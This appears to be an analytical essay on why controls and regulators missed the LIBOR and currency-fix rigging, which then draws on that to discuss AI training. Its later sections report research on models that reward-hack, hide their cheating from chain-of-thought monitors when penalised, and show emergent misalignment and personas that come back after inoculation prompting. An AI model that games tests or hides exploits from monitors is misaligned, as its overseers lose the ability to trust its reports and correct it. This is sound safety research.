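UBS asked for an explanation only when the gap exceeded ten basis points, a threshold it used for every currency and never reconsidered. Traders mostly wanted submissions moved by a basis point or two. Even on the last day of Trader A's June 2009 campaign, UBS raised its yen submission by only three basis points.

The procedures called for regular reports on yen and four less important currencies, but staff produced only one report, on the Australian dollar, so the check never covered the yen submissions. UBS also forgot to send the procedures to anyone who had not helped to write them. The compliance department was supposed to give a second opinion on the reports but ended up doing the first review, which it lacked the skills to do.

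A lower threshold would not have helped much. Suppose the gap between an honest submission and the bank's cost of funds averages zero, with a standard deviation of five basis points. An alarm set at ten points goes off on about 4.6 percent of honest days and about 6.3 percent of days when somebody has shaded the submission by two points. Set at two points, it goes off on 69 percent of honest days and 71 percent of shaded ones. At either threshold, an alarm is almost no evidence of whether the submission was honest.

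Averaging the gap over many days works better. Over 36 independent days, the average of honest gaps would have a standard deviation of only 0.83 basis points, so a steady shift of two basis points would stand out. The investigator would also need to know the traders' positions, because a trader who wants a high rate in January may want a low one in April.

UBS had tried a comparison of this kind in its 2008 review, when it asked the dollar submitter to check four months of his own submissions against the bank's positions. Having him review his own work was an obvious mistake. The FSA also pointed out that the analysis used the bank's net position, in which traders' positions can offset each other. An outsider using the same method would have had the same problem. If one trader gains $2 million from each basis point and another loses $2 million, the net position is zero, and the comparison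 would not detect a favour to either of them. The review also covered only dollars, because newspapers had written about dollars, while most of the documented requests concerned yen.

UBS's internal auditors carried out five audits in six years of the business that made the LIBOR submissions. During the 2009 audit, they knew that the British Bankers' Association wanted banks to audit how they set their rates. They read the procedures and some exception reports, made no recommendations, and left LIBOR submissions out of their final report in May. Trader A's June campaign began a few weeks later.

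### Monitoring the chat rooms

HSBC began regularly monitoring its currency traders' chat rooms in February 2011, but the FCA found that the monitoring failed to detect the collusion over the four o'clock fix. In December 2012 the bank told traders to stop using chat rooms shared with other banks.

The monitoring failure is surprising because the messages were blunt. After the sterling trades that the FCA described, traders congratulated one another on their "nice team work". The FCA did not explain exactly why the monitoring missed such messages, but its notice suggests some reasons. HSBC's policies were general and gave few examples of what a currency trader must not do. Nobody on the trading desk formally supervised the use of chat rooms, and some managers of the business knew about the misconduct or took part in it.

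Currency dealers also had legitimate reasons to talk to competitors. Two banks with opposite orders could trade with each other before the fix, so that neither order reached the market. The FCA accepted that this was not always improper. The Bank of England had heard at meetings with senior dealers that banks discussed their orders in chat rooms. Someone reading only the chats would therefore have seen much that looked like normal business. HSBC also monitored trades, but its monitoring was not designed to detect rigging of the fix. A message about teaming up, followed within the hour by £311 million of sales in one minute, is much more suspicious than either the message or the sales alone.

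### What the regulator had in its files

After the Barclays settlement in 2012, the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, asked the regulator's internal auditors what its staff could have known. The FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013) describes how the auditors loaded 17 million documents and emails from January 2007 to May 2009 into search software. They searched for "IBOR", which matches both LIBOR and EURIBOR, and read each of the roughly 97,000 results.

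The auditors picked out 74 sets of communications that pointed, or could have pointed, to lowballing, where banks submit low rates to look financially healthy. Only 26 referred to it directly, or about one for every 3,700 documents reviewed. The clearest were two telephone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008. The auditors found no reference to traders manipulating rates for profit.

Many of the clues were short remarks in long, widely circulated market updates, so no particular person had to act on them. Staff also had an innocent explanation for LIBOR's drift away from other rates, since banks were hardly lending to one another and the drift would have happened even if every submission had been honest. Publications from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund in 2008 discussed the drift without concluding that banks were lowballing. The FSA was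 busy trying to work out which banks might fail, and it left LIBOR to the bankers' association because submitting to LIBOR was not yet a regulated activity.

The auditors concluded that staff should have considered lowballing, particularly from April 2008, when the clues became more frequent. The auditors had the benefit of hindsight, but their criticism does not depend entirely on it, because they faulted the FSA for never putting the clues together. A file of two dozen ambiguous remarks, including two calls from a panel bank, would have justified asking banks some questions, even though each remark alone was weak evidence of lowballing.

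Turner doubted that closer supervision would have exposed the traders, since a regulator can't put a supervisor in every dealing room. In an FSA statement, he suggested that better whistleblowing procedures, more accountability for top managers and stricter duties to report suspicions might be more effective. UBS had many potential whistleblowers, since besides the about 40 employees directly involved in requests, at least 70 more belonged to the open chats and group emails where colleagues discussed the requests.

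### What statistics and saved messages could prove

On 16 April 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* published a comparison of banks' LIBOR submissions with the rates they were paying on their own short-term debt. Some submissions were suspiciously low. Anyone with market data could have made this comparison, which was a crude statistical screen, meaning a test for patterns that honest behaviour would be unlikely to produce. It helped to start the enquiries that exposed the scandal, although it was a test for lowballing rather than for manipulation by traders. According to Turner, authorities in Britain, America and elsewhere discovered the traders' manipulation only as a by-product of investigating lowballing.

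Later screens were more refined, including one that searched for missing submissions just below the cut-off for LIBOR's average. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, by Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, used another such test and found that a bank with an unusually large stake in a higher LIBOR raised its average submission over the next month by about 0.07 basis points. That shift was too small to see in a single day's figures and emerged only from twelve years of submissions across four currencies and three maturities.

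The test also showed that, up to 2010, the link between stake and submission was more than three times as strong at the five listed banks with the largest fines as at the others. But Gandhi and colleagues warn that they can't say whether a particular bank was manipulating LIBOR at a particular time, and that regulators would struggle to use the method in real time. A test like this can still help investigators decide whose messages to read first.

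On 18 September 2008, Trader A told a broker by telephone that he would pay $50,000 or even $100,000 if the broker kept the six-month yen rate low. The next day, UBS began its nine wash trades with the broker's firm, and its transaction monitoring missed all of them. A pair of trades that cancel each other out might be a mistake or an odd way of managing risk, but the recorded call left little doubt that these were meant to pay the broker.

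Saved messages are much more useful for proving manipulation than for stopping it. The FSA, for example, published its notice on UBS almost six years after Trader A's first campaign of 2007.

### Conduct under scrutiny

In response to the newspaper comparison, UBS and several other banks raised their dollar submissions the next day, 17 April 2008, and the published rate rose too. The effect did not extend to sterling. A UBS manager and a submitter discussed the article on the day it appeared, and one of them called it great. About two hours later, the submitter asked whether the manager wanted a particular sterling rate, and the manager asked for a higher one and got it.

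Fear of exposure also affected where people talked. On 25 June 2009 a UBS submitter invited requests about EURIBOR in a chat group with 58 participants. Later that day a manager told him privately to be careful. The submitter agreed that they should not have discussed it "on public chat", but neither of them suggested stopping.

Currency traders preferred small groups from the start. One HSBC trader said that people in larger chat rooms were too scared to share information. *The Anatomy of Three Scandals* (Stenfors and Muchimba, 2022) reproduces a conversation in which traders from three banks discuss whether to admit another trader. They worried that he might tell the rest of his trading desk or his bank's New York office. The traders were therefore hiding their arrangement from colleagues as well as clients and regulators.

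The risk of getting caught kept each distortion small and limited how much people could gain, but it did not stop the manipulation. In the summer of 2009, Trader A settled for "small drops" in the six-month yen rate, so contracts that reset early in the decline benefited from only part of it.

### After the investigations began

*Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* provides the best evidence that enforcement stopped the manipulation of LIBOR. Gandhi and colleagues compared submissions up to the end of 2010 with those from 2011 and 2012. Banks' submissions tended to follow their estimated stakes in the earlier period, but this link disappeared in the later one, both at the banks with the largest fines and at the rest. New rules can't explain the change, because the authorities did not change the way LIBOR was run until 2013.

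The change came before the fines. Newspapers reported the investigations in March 2011, but Barclays did not settle until June 2012. Knowing that investigators were reading messages seems to have been enough to cause the change.

The perceived chance of getting caught could matter more than the size of a fine, as a rough calculation shows. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that, from 2001 to 2010, the five most heavily fined listed banks gained $4.15 billion in market value from their own manipulation. By August 2017 the same banks had paid about $7.2 billion in penalties. A bank that had foreseen both figures would have found manipulation unprofitable only if it put the chance of getting caught above 58 percent. UBS staff discussed requests to manipulate a benchmark in front of dozens of colleagues, so few of them can have thought the risk was that high. Once the investigations began, any new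 request was likely to reach a regulator.

Both the estimate of banks' gains and the finding that manipulation disappeared are uncertain. Gandhi and colleagues inferred each bank's stake from its share price, which is a noisy measure, and the later period lasted only two years, so small or occasional manipulation could have continued undetected. They also had to control statistically for the financial crisis, which fell in the earlier period. Still, the FCA found that documented manipulation attempts at Rabobank stopped in January 2011, which fits the same timing.

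The gold and currency fixes give less reason for confidence. Daniel Plunkett placed his orders in the gold fix the day after his employer, Barclays, settled over LIBOR in June 2012. The FCA found that HSBC failed to control its currency desk from January 2008 to October 2013, a period that ended almost 16 months after the Barclays settlement. The FCA's notice doesn't date each attempt to rig the currency fix, so it doesn't show how much of the rigging came after the settlement.

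HSBC responded to the Barclays case with a review that put submission-based benchmarks first. The committee on currency benchmarks that it set up in April 2013 was to follow the same order. The FCA took HSBC's inadequate response to the LIBOR cases into account when setting its fine, which was £216 million after a 30 percent discount for settling early.

These findings are consistent with each other if penalties deter people mainly where they expect investigators to look. LIBOR submitters knew regulators were reading their messages. A currency trader could tell himself that his case was different because he was making real trades and had not submitted a false rate.

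### Why outsiders did not notice

Stenfors and Muchimba think the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which people offend if the gain exceeds the expected punishment, leaves out something important. They accept that the gains from rigging were obvious, but ask how banks could rig such enormous markets for years without outsiders noticing. They argue that neither incentives nor weak controls can explain this.

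Part of their answer is that banks in these markets have to deal with one another, so competitors talk constantly and a conspiracy looks like ordinary conversation. They also compare a trading desk to a playground game, in which each new child learns the rules from the others, helps to adjust them and teaches them to the next, until nobody remembers who invented them. LIBOR encouraged this because submitters had to guess what other submitters would say. The banks had also largely written the official rules themselves, and the harshest penalty, expulsion from the panel, was never used.

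At least 14 of the 18 banks on the dollar LIBOR panel have paid fines or settlements over LIBOR, and at least 14 have paid them over currencies. Outsiders had assumed that the markets were too big to rig. When the currency scandal broke, an academic told Bloomberg that even governments had trouble moving exchange rates.

A more recent case shows that complete records are not enough either. In 2020 JP Morgan agreed to pay $920 million over hundreds of thousands of spoof orders placed on electronic exchanges over at least eight years. In one example from June 2010, the exchange recorded and timed every step as a trader offered 20 Treasury bond futures for sale, then placed an order to buy 2,000 that he did not intend to honour. The apparent demand attracted a buyer for the 20 within 59 milliseconds, and the trader cancelled the large order in less than a second.

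Stenfors and Muchimba are persuasive about why nobody raised the alarm. Larger fines do not lead people to report a practice that everyone around them has learned is normal, nor do they explain why a submitter altered a rate when it made no difference to him. But conventions alone do not easily explain why the signs of LIBOR manipulation disappeared at so many banks soon after investigators arrived, because the risk of getting caught had changed much faster than a culture normally does.

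### Penalising what the monitor can see

AI developers have a source of evidence that banks lacked. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor all of it for signs of cheating. An obvious next step is to include the monitor's verdict in the training reward.

Baker and colleagues (2025) tested this step by penalising a model during reinforcement learning when a monitor found its written reasoning suspicious. According to the summary of the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), the penalty can remove the visible evidence of cheating faster than it removes the cheating. The model may keep exploiting the task without mentioning the exploit in its reasoning.

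This can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose that on a hard task 70 percent of attempts are honest, 28 percent cheat openly and 2 percent cheat covertly. Honest attempts succeed 30 percent of the time. Cheating succeeds unless the monitor catches it, and caught attempts score zero. The monitor catches 95 percent of open cheating and 10 percent of covert cheating, so the average scores are 0.30 for honest attempts, 0.05 for open cheating and 0.90 for covert cheating. If each kind of attempt then becomes more or less common in proportion to its score, the mix changes as follows.

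| Round of training | Honest | Open cheating | Hidden cheating | Attempts the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 28% | 2% | 27% |
| 1 | 87% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| 2 | 79% | 1% | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.1% | 44% | 4% |

After two rounds, the monitor flags only about a ninth as many attempts as it did at the start, but a fifth of attempts still involve cheating. The number of flags has become a poor measure of how much cheating remains, and a developer who looked only at that number would think the problem was almost solved. After three rounds, there is more cheating than before training began. The monitor still reduces cheating, since without it 94 percent of attempts would involve cheating by then.

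A harsher penalty, like a large fine, can reverse this. If a caught attempt loses more than 6 points, hidden cheating scores worse on average than honest work even with a 10 percent chance of detection. This assumes the monitor never flags honest attempts. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of them, it penalises honest and cheating attempts equally often, and no penalty is large enough to make cheating score worse. In training, a penalty can only make conduct less common when the monitor detects it, whereas banks that regulators never fined in the LIBOR case could read about the investigations and change their behaviour.

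### The same low reading in good and bad runs

Zhou and Tao tested how much a developer can learn from a low monitor score. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on small programming problems. The model's reward depended on passing the one test it could see for each problem. The researchers kept other tests hidden so they could tell a working program from one that only satisfied the visible test.

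Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its answer, because the main exploit in this setting let it settle very early. Both had passed a check before training, in which they correctly told a cheating attempt from an honest one about three times in four. Zhou and Tao then trained the model three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed between runs.

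At the end of training, the typical monitor score was zero in all six runs. The share of attempts that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one ranged from 9 to 94 percent, and in three of the runs the model cheated on almost every attempt. A third monitor, which read the model's internal activity, also scored near zero, but cheating reached at least 95 percent in all of its runs. During training, the researchers took this monitor's readings at a different point from the one where they had validated it, so it gave almost no useful signal.

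This resembles UBS's exception reports, which could be clean whether submissions were honest or false. Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a check on behaviour that plays no part in training. Hidden tests provided that check here because the main exploit was to write code for the visible test, but they can miss other kinds of cheating. The experiment was small, with three runs per monitor, and used training settings in which earlier researchers had often seen cheating. It shows that a low reading can mislead, but not how often this happens in a large commercial training run.

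One response is to keep the monitor out of the reward and use it only to raise an alarm. The developer can then repair the task that made cheating possible, as one would fix a financial benchmark that was too easy to move. Discarding every model that sets off the alarm still creates some selection for hidden cheating, though far less than thousands of training updates would. Suppose five of ten trained models are honest, four cheat openly and one cheats undetected. Rejecting the four raises the hidden cheater's share from a tenth to a sixth. Zhou and Tao also cite research in which supervising only a model's outputs led it to obscure its reasoning, so leaving the reasoning unpenalised does not guarantee that it stays informative.

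### Allowing the exploit during training

If developers can't detect every exploit, they can try to limit the damage from the ones they miss. Anthropic found that models which learn to cheat also become more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other, often worse, kinds elsewhere.

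MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent with inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that the exploit was allowed and dropping that instruction afterwards. Training a model that cheats against its instructions may strengthen a general tendency to break rules, but a model that has permission to use the exploit is still following its instructions. The exploit can still earn reward, so the developer still has to fix the task.

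Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this and two other remedies can leave bad behaviour that returns in particular contexts. One of the other remedies is to dilute bad training data with good. To test this, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of general questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

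They saw a stronger version of this with inoculation prompting. After training on one dataset, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used a certain format. Adding an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters during training cut this to 1 percent or less in seven of ten runs. But when they used the same prompt at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. In some runs, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only when the wording of the test prompt was very close to that of the inoculation prompt.

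In all these experiments, models learned by imitating examples, whereas the models MacDiarmid and colleagues studied learned from their own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself. With the inoculation prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. It no longer gave any with harmless or opposite prompts. A similar change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. The problem is probably smaller in commercial training than in the worst of these tests, but there is no good reason to assume it is absent.

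Dubiński and colleagues still consider the remedies useful, because they often remove the bad behaviour from ordinary conversations and make it rarer elsewhere. But a developer who tests only ordinary conversations may wrongly conclude that the behaviour has gone. UBS made a comparable mistake when it reviewed only its dollar submissions. However, a model that responds to a cue may simply have learned to behave differently when the cue is present, without hiding anything.

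A developer can't test every possible prompt, so it has to choose which ones to test. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under various prompts with its activity under the original inoculation prompt. The closer the match, the more strongly a prompt tended to bring back the suppressed behaviour. Similarity of internal activity predicted this effect better than similarity of wording. A developer who kept a record of the inoculation prompt could use the same comparison to decide which ordinary prompts to test first.
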